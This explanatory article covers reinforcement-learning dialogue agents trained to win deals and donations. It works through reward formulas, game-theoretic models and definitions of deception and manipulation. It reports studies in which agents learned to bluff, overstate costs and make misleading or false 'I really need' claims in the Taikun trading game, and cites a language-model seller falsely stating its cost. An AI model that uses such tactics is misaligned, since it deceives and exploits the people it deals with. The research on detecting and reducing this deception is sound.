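# Deception and persuasion learned by dialogue agents trained to win deals and donations

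## Dialogue agents rewarded for what their partner does

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with someone, in speech or text, to get something done. Engineers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries out utterances, a scoring rule turns the outcome of the conversation into a number (the reward), and an update makes the utterances that preceded a high reward more likely. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built agents whose reward depends on what the other party does, such as accepting a price, picking the camera that a shop wants to sell, or giving money to a charity. Some of these agents learned to mislead the people or programs they talked to, although no one had instructed them to. In the best-known case, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a negotiator built at Facebook sometimes asked for items that were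 worth nothing to it and later gave them up as a concession.

An agent's partner is the person or program it talks to. A booking assistant and its partner have little to disagree about. When a traveller wants a hotel room, the assistant asks for the location, price range and room type, confirms each of these "slots", and searches a database. *Reinforcement Learning of Argumentation Dialogue Policies in Negotiation* (Georgila and Traum, 2011) gives a typical scoring rule for such a system: 100 points for every slot filled and confirmed, minus 5 points for every turn the system takes. A system that fills and confirms three slots in six turns scores 270 points. The traveller also wants the slots to be right and the conversation to be short, so a misunderstanding is bad for both sides.

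A dialogue agent trained to negotiate or persuade is rewarded for a decision that its partner may have good reason not to make. In *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*, Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014) point out that designers can reward an agent only for reaching its own goal, which makes it "selfish", or for the user's goal as well, which makes it cooperative. Their agent, a camera salesperson, was cooperative. Its reward averaged the customer's satisfaction, success in selling the intended camera, and the naturalness of the dialogue. Most negotiating agents are closer to the selfish kind and are rewarded only for what their own side gets from the deal.

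### One training dialogue, step by step

Georgila and Traum's agent, which is simple enough to describe in full, plays a florist who shares a shop with a grocer. The florist wants the shop cool to keep the flowers fresh, while the grocer wants it warm so that customers feel comfortable.

Before each move, the program reads the state of the dialogue, a summary of what has happened so far. Here the summary has eight entries: whose turn it is, which temperature each side last supported, whether an argument or an offer is on the table and from whom, what temperature the offer names, and the same details for the latest rejected offer. Together they allow 4,374 states. The program then picks one of twelve moves, such as arguing for a low temperature, offering a middle one, accepting, rejecting or handing over the turn. It usually picks the move that has worked best in that state, but sometimes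 tries another, because it can discover better moves only by trying them. The partner replies, the state changes, and the cycle repeats until the two agree or the dialogue ends without a deal.

The main reward comes only then. The florist gains 800 points for agreement on a low temperature and 400 for a compromise, and loses 800 for any other outcome. The florist also loses 10 points for each move by either side, to discourage rambling. The quickest win takes four moves (offer, hand over the turn, accept, hand over the turn), so it earns 760 points.

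The update carries this result back to the moves that led to it. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, give the standard rule, a close relative of the one that trained the florist:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it makes move a in state s. The immediate reward is r, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the moves a′ available in s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for some closing move starts at zero. One dialogue in which that move earns 800 points raises the estimate to 80, and a second raises it to 152. Each estimate also depends on the estimates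 for the next state, so over many dialogues an argument made several turns before the deal comes to have a high value too.

Agents that write free text cannot keep a table of states, so the update acts on the probabilities of words. Lewis and colleagues waited until a dialogue had finished and then weighted the agent's own words by

γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score, μ is the average score so far, t is the word's position and T is the length of the dialogue. A positive weight makes the word more probable in that context and a negative weight makes it less so. They set γ to 0.95. With a score of 8 against an average of 5, the last word gets a weight of 3 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.1.

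The training loop has changed little since large language models arrived. In Tabacof and Joglekar's *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), the agent is a language model that sells to another language model, negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms over at most twelve rounds. If the two agree, the seller's reward is the contract's value to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they don't, the reward is −0.3. The seller also loses a little for malformed messages and for prolonging the negotiation. None of the three scoring rules includes a term for whether the agent's statements were true.

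### Who plays the partner

Reinforcement learning usually requires thousands of dialogues, according to Georgila and Traum, who ran 20,000 training iterations for each of their policies. Georgila (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning of Two-Issue Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, generated four sets of 50,000 dialogues for an agent that had to settle the food and the day for a party. Human conversation is slow by comparison. Hiraoka and colleagues recorded 34 sales dialogues between people, each about ten minutes long. At that pace, 20,000 dialogues would take more than 3,300 hours, and for much of that time the human partner would be talking to a program that had not yet learned anything.

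Dialogue agents can still be trained live with real users. Georgila and colleagues date the first such experiment to 2002, when a system learned only how much initiative to leave to users and whether to confirm what they had told it. Faster algorithms and crowdsourcing later allowed researchers to train whole policies this way, but they more commonly use a simulated partner, a program that stands in for the human.

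Georgila and Traum built their simulated partners from fifteen short recorded dialogues, which they used to estimate how likely each move was to follow the two before it, and then added rules by hand. Their most stubborn grocer has a counter that goes up by one whenever the florist argues for a low or middle temperature and down by four whenever the florist argues for a high one. When the counter reaches four, the grocer starts to support the middle temperature, but it never accepts the low one. The florist can therefore reach a compromise if it keeps arguing for a low or middle temperature. The quality and truth of the arguments have no effect, because the simulated grocer registers only which temperature each one supports. A person might notice a falsehood, take offence, or leave, but an agent will learn to allow for these reactions only if someone has built them into the simulation. Georgila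 and colleagues add that a good simulated partner is as hard to build as a good agent, because both have to negotiate.

Agents that produce their own sentences usually begin with imitation training (also called supervised or likelihood training), in which the program learns to predict each next word in recorded human dialogues. Each update raises the probability of the word that the person actually wrote. The resulting model can hold a conversation and makes the moves people make, roughly as often as they make them, but the training does not favour a move because it wins. Reward training then starts from this model, so comparing the same agent before and after reward training comes close to isolating what the reward added.

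In self-play, the agent converses with a copy or an earlier version of itself, so no one has to build a separate partner. When Lewis and colleagues let both copies learn, the copies' language drifted away from anything a person would write, so they froze the partner at the imitation stage and trained only the other side. Georgila and colleagues, whose agents exchanged coded offers with no free text, trained two agents with different preferences at the same time because real negotiators adapt. For example, people who face an arrogant, uncooperative colleague may change their whole strategy to punish him, which a frozen partner cannot do.

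### Deception, bluff, persuasion and manipulation

Deception here means communication that leads the partner to a false belief and that training or planning selected because the belief helps the agent. For example, a seller's agent deceives if it tells a buyer "someone else has already offered more" when nobody has, and it learned to say this because the line closed deals. This definition is close to the one in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, which counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The definition used here does not require conscious intention, though whether deception requires intention is disputed.

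To bluff is to pretend to be in a stronger position than you are. In bargaining, a bluff is usually about the reservation price, the worst price at which a buyer or seller would still take the deal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give the example of a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get it elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so any price in between leaves both better off. A seller who says "I can't go below $1.80" is bluffing.

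Feigned interest means asking for something the negotiator does not value, then later pretending that giving it up is a sacrifice. Suppose two people are dividing apples and oranges, and one of them has no use for oranges. She insists on having the oranges, lets the other person talk her out of it, and gets the apples in return, possibly without saying anything false.

Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. In the dialogues that Georgila and Traum's agent was based on, a grocer tries to persuade a florist by giving a reason the florist can weigh, that people in a warm shop buy more cold drinks.

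Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting the partner's judgement. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of guilt-tripping someone into a charitable donation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* adds nagging and threats to sulk. A guilt trip can consist entirely of true sentences, so manipulation need not involve deception. The exact boundary is contested. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* argues that the "bypassing rationality" definition excludes some cases of manipulation and includes innocent ones, such as accepting what others tell us without conscious reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes manipulation as influence that the target does not fully notice or understand. Hiraoka and colleagues' sales agent is hard to classify because it could use framing,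 which means describing a product in emotionally charged words. A glowing description of a camera may inform a customer, sway him, or both.

The studies count different forms of deception differently. *The Point of No Return* (2026) sets up a used-car sale in which the seller knows of an oil leak and the buyer asks questions. The seller could falsely say that the engine does not leak. He could say that he checked the oil this morning and the level was fine, which may be true but still misleads the buyer. Or he could talk about the tyres and not mention the engine.

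Miceli-Barone and colleagues score these differences on a five-point honesty scale. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement scores 1, and withholding information without lying scores 2, the neutral midpoint. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) uses an older military theory in which "hiding the true" is one of the two basic ways to deceive, alongside "showing the false". The same silence can therefore be neutral in one study and deceptive in another. On the definition used here, whether silence is deceptive depends on its effect on the other party. A buyer who keeps her limit to herself leaves the seller uncertain, as every negotiator expects, whereas a seller who dodges a question about the engine may leave the buyer believing that the engine is sound.

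The messages an agent can send also limit what a study can find. Georgila and colleagues' fruit-dividing agents could only make and accept offers. Neither agent could lie about its preferences, because it had no way to state them. At most, it could mislead through the pattern of its offers. An agent that writes free text can use all three forms.

### From coded moves to language models

The first agents of this kind negotiated in coded moves. Georgila and colleagues date the work to 2005, when English and Heeman trained two agents together on a furniture-layout task. Georgila and Traum introduced florist and grocer agents in 2011, and Georgila introduced party planners in 2013. Hiraoka and colleagues' camera salesperson appeared in 2014, as did the fruit-dividing agents and agents that traded resources in a small simulated game and could misstate what they needed.

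The Facebook negotiator of 2017 learned from and produced ordinary text instead of the coded moves used by earlier systems. In 2019 researchers released a corpus that later persuasion agents could learn from, made up of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to a charity. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy.

The recent agents are general-purpose language models further trained with rewards. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained bargaining agents to make a profit and rated their honesty. In Liu's *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller must divide a limited number of turns among several possible buyers. Tabacof and Joglekar trained seller models of four sizes with the same scoring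 rule.

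## When a reward for agreement favours misleading the partner

An agent that earns its reward by getting someone to agree can have a reason to mislead them. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on what its partner does.
2. What the partner does depends on what the partner believes.
3. Some false beliefs lead the partner to act in ways that earn the agent more than true beliefs would.
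4. The reward includes no penalty for falsehood.

If all four premises hold, reward training will make misleading messages more common, provided that the agent tries them often enough for their higher reward to affect training. This doesn't depend on what the agent wants or understands. Any of the premises can fail, however, and a simple numerical example of a sale shows how much the result depends on the partner.

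### A seller that overstates its cost

A seller has an item that cost 60. The buyer will pay up to 100, and both sides know this, but only the seller knows the cost. They agree to split the apparent surplus, so the price is halfway between 100 and whatever cost the seller claims. An honest seller says 60 and sells at 80, so each side gains 20. If the seller says 80 and the buyer believes it, the price rises to 90, and the seller gains 30 while the buyer gains 10.

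The buyer may instead take offence or go elsewhere. Suppose the false claim ends the deal with probability q, leaving the seller with nothing. Lying then earns 30(1 − q) on average, which is more than the honest gain of 20 when q is below one third. If q is 0.2, the average is 24. Over many dialogues, the program's estimates of the gain settle near 24 for claiming 80 and near 20 for claiming 60, so it learns to make the false claim.

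A penalty for failing to agree, like the one Tabacof and Joglekar gave their contract sellers, makes lying riskier. If the seller loses 10 whenever talks collapse, lying is worthwhile only when 30(1 − q) − 10q exceeds 20, so q has to be below one quarter. Without the penalty, a claimed cost of 98 gains the seller 39 if the buyer believes it, and this larger lie is worthwhile as long as q is below about 0.49, but more buyers will presumably refuse a price of 99.

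If a simulated buyer always splits the apparent surplus and never walks away, q is zero for every claim. The seller then does best by claiming a cost just under 100, which lets it keep almost the whole surplus of 40. The same seller may do badly with people. If half of them left on hearing a cost of 80, that lie would earn 15 on average, less than honesty earns.

Language models already make claims of this kind. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, includes a conversation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that contains a false claim about cost. The conversation comes from the condition in which the models had the least information.

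### What can break the argument

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an agent can have an incentive and never act on it. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to influence a buyer's belief if its actions can raise its reward by changing that belief. It may still fail to do so because it has too little data or capacity, or because training settles on a strategy that is merely decent. If the seller starts out overstating its cost in one dialogue in a thousand, a run of 20,000 dialogues would contain about twenty such claims at that rate, which may or may not be enough for it to learn that overstating raises its reward.

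Designers can also train the agent as if its messages had no effect on its partner. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried this in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The agent learned the honest policy in the game where it could earn some reward without influencing anyone, but it learned nothing in the game where influence was the only source of reward. A sales agent would be in the same position as in the second game, since it is rewarded only for influencing the customer. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a program that checked each candidate policy and rejected deceptive ones. The agent stayed honest in both games and still got the highest score possible for an honest policy, but the program had to test every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

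When two parties have the same interests, as the booking assistant and the traveller do, neither gains by misleading the other. A buyer and a seller both want a deal, but once they have decided to make one, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

If the buyer can check the seller's claims, the seller can still keep quiet. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of economic theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If a seller with an invoice had paid 95 for the item, they would gladly show it, so a refusal suggests that they paid less. This protects only a buyer who draws that inference, and a simulated buyer may not.

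A seller who lies to a repeat customer risks losing later sales. Suppose that after each sale there is a 90% chance of another on the same terms, and that a buyer who discovers a lie never returns. An honest seller can expect to earn 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200 in total. A seller who lies every time, with each lie discovered with probability p, can expect 30/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which is more than 200 only if p is below 1 in 18. But Lewis and colleagues and Tabacof and Joglekar scored each dialogue separately, so a customer who doesn't come back has no effect on the reward. Designers could extend the reward over many dialogues, though Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon also gives an agent more opportunities to manipulate.

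Developers of language models often anchor the agent to human speech as well. They subtract a penalty when its choice of words drifts away from that of the model it started from. With the usual form of this penalty, the policy that scores best is

π(m) ∝ π₀(m) · exp(r(m)/β)

where π₀(m) is the starting model's probability of sending message m, r(m) is the average reward for m, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model overstates the seller's cost in 1% of dialogues, and that the lie earns 30 and the truth 20. If β is 10, the share of lies rises to about 3%. If β is 2, it rises to about 60%. The anchor also preserves whatever dishonesty was in the human dialogues. Carroll and colleagues note that models can learn to manipulate simply by imitating people who do it.

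### Partners who expect exaggeration

The seller's lie worked because the buyer believed it. A buyer who knows how sellers behave will give such a claim less weight. Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener cannot verify them. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both.

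In the textbook version, the sender sees a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends the receiver a report. The receiver then picks an action y. Her payoff is −(y − x)², so she wants y to match x. The sender's payoff is −(y − x − b)², so he wants y to exceed x by b, his bias. With a bias of 0.1, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6 if the receiver believed every report. The receiver knows this, so exact reports cannot be credible.

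Vague reports can be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains x. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 0.3. If the sender says "low", the receiver picks 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, and if he says "high", she picks 0.65. A sender who sees 0.29 would like her to choose 0.39. Since 0.15 is slightly closer to that than 0.65 is, he truthfully says "low". Once the bias reaches 0.25, the receiver can learn nothing from him and ignores what he says, which game theorists call babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is an equilibrium if both sides want exactly the same thing, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk gives neither side more than babbling would.

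Conflict makes the sender's messages less informative, but it doesn't leave the receiver with systematically false beliefs, because in this model she knows his bias and his strategy. The same reasoning applies to the sale. Every seller wants the buyer to think the cost is high, whatever it really is, so a buyer who understands this gives the claim little weight. An agent can keep gaining from deception only if its partner trusts it more than its behaviour warrants.

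In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) examined whether training produces such a situation. They replaced the sender with a program that learns by the Q-value update described earlier. The receiver knew the program's current policy at every step and responded as well as possible. With no bias, the program learned to communicate even when its messages started out meaningless, and in the baseline setting it secured at least 98% of the value of full disclosure. With a bias, it never settled on a fixed policy. In simulations it sent the same message for all high values of x, and for lower values it kept switching to messages that stood for slightly higher values. The receiver corrected for this at once, and both sides ended up better off than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

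Calvano and colleagues also found exaggeration when the sender and receiver had identical interests. The sending program sometimes picked a message at random to explore, so the receiver responded to every message with a little caution, and the sender learned to overstate to compensate.

Few people will know an agent's current policy as well as this receiver does. At the opposite extreme, a frozen partner like the one Lewis and colleagues used continues to interpret messages as it did before the agent started to exaggerate, so exaggeration keeps raising the agent's reward throughout training.

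### Private values and lost deals

When each side alone knows what a deal is worth to it, some deals that would have benefited both will fall through. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an item. They assumed that the two values are independent and that each can fall anywhere within a known range, with the two ranges overlapping. Both sides care only about their expected gain in money, and either can refuse to take part. Under these conditions, no bargaining rule leads to a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the subsidy must average at least 16.7 per negotiation.

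Their main example resembles the sale above. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 25 and a buyer with limit v offers 2v/3 + 8.3. A seller with a cost of 60 asks for 65, and a buyer with a limit of 100 offers 75, so they trade at 70. If the buyer's limit is 80, he offers about 62 and they make no deal, although one would have created a gain of 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for these ranges no other bargaining rule does better on average.

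This doesn't prove that bargainers must lie. For any equilibrium, there is a rule that produces the same outcomes and gives both sides a reason to report their values honestly, because it adjusts the prices for them. Since the outcomes are the same, the same deals are lost even when both sides are honest.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude some cases to which people might want to apply it. In one scenario used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the seller's reservation price for a kilogram of rice lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. These ranges only touch, so a fixed price of $2.10 would always suit both. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility can also disappear if the traders are sufficiently averse to risk. That exception is unlikely to help an agent whose reward is its profit, because maximising average profit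 makes it indifferent to risk.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. The theorem predicts this, but poor bargaining could also explain it. Language models don't reliably bargain the way theory assumes. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, for example, the less informed side usually got the better price.

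### Whether an agent without intentions can deceive

The usual account of human deception requires an intention to mislead. A table of estimated rewards has no obvious intentions, so some would say the seller in the example produces false statements but doesn't deceive anyone.

Biologists faced this problem first. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, presumably without intending anything. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that a signal or other trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. By function they mean the effect that explains why the trait exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A monkey that gives an alarm call after mistaking something for a predator misinforms the others without deceiving them, since alarm calls exist because they are right often enough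 to be useful. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to people, so their behaviour counts as deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not they intend it.

One way to measure misinformation, which Artiga and Paternotte take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is to ask how a message m changes the probability of a state q:

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) )

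Suppose the buyer first thinks costs of 60 and 80 are equally likely, then hears "80" and gives 80 a probability of 0.9. The score for 80 is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, and the score for the true cost of 60 is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits. The message carries misinformation because it made the buyer think the true cost was less likely. For a message to be deceptive, Skyrms also required the sender to benefit and the receiver to lose. Artiga and Paternotte drop both conditions, since a white lie can help the person who hears it.

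Reward training fits the functional definition well because it favours behaviour that succeeds, as natural selection does in fireflies. If the seller often says 80 because saying so misled buyers and raised the price, the claim is deceptive. To test whether that is why the claim became common, researchers could train one seller with buyers who don't know the cost and another with buyers who do. If only the first seller learns to say 80, it probably did so because the claim misled buyers. If both say it equally often, they may have picked it up from human dialogues.

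In *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues still required deception to be intentional, but defined intention in terms of behaviour. In Sahbane and colleagues' restatement, an agent deceives its partner about a proposition if the agent intentionally causes the partner's decision, the partner has a false belief about the proposition, and the agent does not believe the proposition itself. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about, so that it would be just as willing to do something else if the outcome were certain anyway.

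Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and its opponent wants to attack only a weak one. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak army is retreating. The opponent attacks if it sees a retreat. A weak army therefore scores 2 by defending its position and 1 by retreating, so it defends, and the opponent wrongly takes it to be strong. If the opponent could never attack, retreating would score 3 and the weak army would retreat. It defended to prevent the attack, so by this definition it deceived its opponent.

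The same test works for the seller. Researchers could fix the price at 90 whatever the seller says, and see whether it goes back to stating its true cost. The result can be hard to interpret in practice. If honesty brings no separate advantage, the seller has no reason to change and may keep saying 80 out of habit. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a misleading result in the other direction. At a user's request, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how.

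They also discuss a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. By their test, it had never intended to get the coin. A seller agent rewarded for high prices could likewise have learned to do something that merely coincided with high prices in training, such as naming large numbers.

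A false statement by itself is therefore weak evidence. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, an independent preprint, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, although nothing connects the denial to any advantage. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that help the model with falsehoods that don't. A model that has traded benefits from denying it, but one that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model tends to produce only the helpful falsehood, the advantage probably contributes to the choice. For the seller, the test would be whether it overstates its cost when that raises the price and understates it when a rule rewards low claims.

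The two kinds of definition are closer than they sound. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates Ward and colleagues' definition, including the word "intentionally", and calls it functional because researchers can apply it to observable behaviour. The definitions still differ, mostly in the time they consider. A functional definition depends on why training made a message common, while Ward and colleagues' definition depends on what the agent would do now if circumstances changed. A seller that repeats an old lie out of habit, after it has stopped affecting the price, could therefore meet a functional definition but not Ward and colleagues'.

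### Criteria for manipulation

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which they analyse in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each of these is difficult to measure, so they don't offer them as a finished definition. Researchers can look for incentives in the training set-up, including both the data and the reward. To judge intent, Carroll and colleagues look for signs that the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour affects some objective. A misleading message that an agent sends once while exploring at random would therefore not count as intentional.

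Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Researchers can measure covertness by asking people what they noticed, but the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns against relying on it in every case. Guilt-tripping is a difficult case because a donor may see exactly what a fundraiser is doing and still give in. Carroll and colleagues would call open but unwelcome pressure coercion, though a guilt trip leaves the donor free to refuse.

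To measure harm, researchers have to decide what would have happened otherwise. The buyer who paid 90 for an item worth 100 to him is 10 worse off than if the seller had been honest, and 10 better off than if he had bought nothing. Researchers who compared him only with people who made no deal would conclude that the lie helped him. Comparing what the partner believes with what is true avoids that decision, which is one reason some later experiments do it.

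## Simulated trading games in which the agent could lie

Efstathiou and Lemon (2014) ran an early test of the argument about misleading sellers, using a small trading game called Taikun. In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, they gave an agent three statements that could mislead its partner and rewarded it only for winning. The agent learned to use these statements and won more games.

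In Taikun, two players collect wheat, rock and sheep. The agent wins if it is the first to hold four wheat and five rocks. Its partner, a program with hand-written rules, needs four wheat and five sheep. Each starts with one of everything. At the start of every round, the game secretly picks one of each player's resources at random and adds two to it or removes one, so neither player knows what the other holds. The agent can then propose to swap one item for another, and the partner answers "OK" or "No". Then the partner proposes and the agent answers. Someone will eventually win even if nobody trades, but good trades bring the win sooner.

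The agent gets 1,000 points for a win, 500 for a draw and −100 for a loss. It learns by SARSA, which resembles the Q-value update but uses the estimate for the move the agent actually makes next instead of the highest estimate. The agent sees only its own resources and whose turn it is, which gives 16,000 possible states. Efstathiou and Lemon trained it over 1.5 million games and tested it in another 20,000.

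The first partner ignores everything except offers. It never accepts rock, which it doesn't need, and gives up wheat or sheep only when it has more than enough. An agent that moves at random loses 66% of its games against this partner. The trained agent lost 45.555% and won 49.5%, mostly by offering sheep for rock and rejecting nearly everything the partner proposed.

### What the agent learned to claim

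Efstathiou and Lemon then let the agent say "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or "I really need sheep" instead of making an offer. They also made the partner "gullible", so it became less willing to give whatever the agent claimed to need. According to Efstathiou's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations* (2016), the partner starts each game equally willing to give any of the three resources, at 33.3% each. When the agent claims to need one, the partner's willingness to give it falls by 5 percentage points and its willingness to give each of the others rises by 2.5.

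With the three statements available, the agent won 59.17% of games and the partner 39.755%. The agent's share of wins was 9.67 points higher than without the statements, and its margin over the partner rose by 15.47 points, from 3.945 to 19.415. The paper's abstract says that the agent "can learn to win an additional 15.47% of games", but this figure is the increase in the margin.

The agent rarely lied by saying that it needed sheep, even though this lie makes the partner more willing to give up wheat and rock, the two things the agent is trying to collect. It said this only 18 times in the 20,000 test games. It said "I really need wheat" 68,974 times and "I really need rock" 87,123 times, or nearly eight times per game in total. Both claims were true, since the agent needed wheat and rock to win.

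Efstathiou and Lemon explain that the true claims misled the partner by implication. Both players know there are three resources and that winning takes more than one, so a player who says "I really need rock" suggests that it doesn't really need the other two. This would count as misleading but technically true on the honesty scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues later used for bargaining models.

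Under the partner's rule, in a game with the average number of each claim, its willingness to give sheep would rise from 33% to about 53%, while its willingness to give wheat would fall to 27% and rock to 20%. Those figures match the agent's real needs quite well. In effect, the partner would have worked out that the agent wanted wheat and rock, and would have responded by giving away sheep, which the partner itself needed. The agent could then sell the sheep back for rock. The agent also made about 27 moves per game, compared with 14 before it had the statements, so games evidently lasted longer, as they would if the claims worked largely by keeping the partner from finishing. If the agent mixed the two claims within a game, which the totals can't show, some of its advantage came from exploiting a bad rule and not from any lasting false belief, which is easier to call manipulation than deception.

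Other training runs produced outright lies. *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, a shorter paper by Efstathiou and Lemon from the same year, used a simpler version of SARSA, gave draws the same reward as wins and trained the agent for 5.5 million games. Wins rose from 49.23% to 55.585%, and the agent's frequent claims were that it needed wheat, which was true, and sheep, which was false. Efstathiou reports another run in which the agent made all three claims often, and a repeat in which the lie about sheep was more common than the claim about rock. The reward favoured claims that shifted the partner's willingness to trade in the agent's favour. Several combinations of true and false claims did that, and the agent's choice among them varied with the learning method and from run to run.

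The size of the gain depended heavily on the partner. In the runs with all three claims, the partner played a weaker strategy, and its willingness to give each resource carried over from one game to the next. Against this partner, the agent won 88.7% of test games, up from 51%. Against a partner that combined the strict rules with the gullible response, it won 10,137 of 20,000 games, slightly fewer than the 10,205 it had won with no claims.

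### Penalties for getting caught

In these runs, only the loss of a turn discouraged the agent from making claims. Efstathiou and Lemon therefore gave the partner a chance of noticing each attempt at manipulation. The chance starts at one in ten and rises with every claim until the tenth, which the partner is certain to notice. When the partner notices an attempt, it refuses to trade for the rest of the game in one version and wins immediately in the other.

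When exposure only ended trading, the agent kept making claims and won 53.2% of games to the partner's 45.15%. When exposure lost the game, the agent won 36.125%, barely more than an agent that moved at random against the original partner. It had almost stopped making the two true claims, but it told the lie about sheep 19,435 times in 20,000 games, or about once per game.

This was a poor strategy, since the agent could have won about half its games by never making a claim. Efstathiou and Lemon attributed the result to training the agent for only 350,000 games, and expected that with more practice it would at least match the original agent. Efstathiou later confirmed this by training it for the full 1.5 million games, after which it won 49.7% of its games and made no claims.

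| What happens when the partner notices | Training games | Agent wins | Partner wins | "Need wheat" per game | "Need rock" per game | "Need sheep" (false) per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner never notices | 1,500,000 | 59.2% | 39.8% | 3.4 | 4.4 | under 0.01 |
| Partner stops trading | 35,000 | 53.2% | 45.2% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Partner stops trading | 150,000 | 50.9% | 46.3% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
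| Agent loses the game | 350,000 | 36.1% | 61.2% | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Agent loses the game | 1,500,000 | 49.7% | 46.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the seller example, a lie benefits the seller only while the risk of losing the deal is low enough, and the retrained agents behave much as that example predicts. Partway through training, however, an agent under a heavy penalty was lying in nearly every game and doing badly. Someone who tested it only then would have concluded that the penalty had made it replace true claims with false ones.

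The follow-up paper *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014) varied both the penalty and the chance of exposure. According to its abstract, the agent can win "an additional 4.5% of games" when each claim carries a 10% risk of exposure and exposure makes the partner stop trading. This figure too appears to be the agent's margin over its partner, because in the thesis the agent trained for 150,000 games won 50.86% to the partner's 46.33%. It won only 1.4 percentage points more than the agent that could make no claims. Halving the initial risk to 5% raised its share of wins to 51.785%.

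These penalties applied equally to true and false claims. The partner noticed a true "I really need rock" exactly as often as a false "I really need sheep", so avoiding the penalties gave the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. *Detecting Deception in Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (Vourliotakis, Efstathiou and Rieser, 2014) introduced partners that look for contradictions instead. If the agent says it really needs wheat and then agrees to give wheat away, such a partner treats the claim as a lie. A stricter version also checks the claim against what the agent does in the next round, and another makes some allowance for the random change in resources between rounds.

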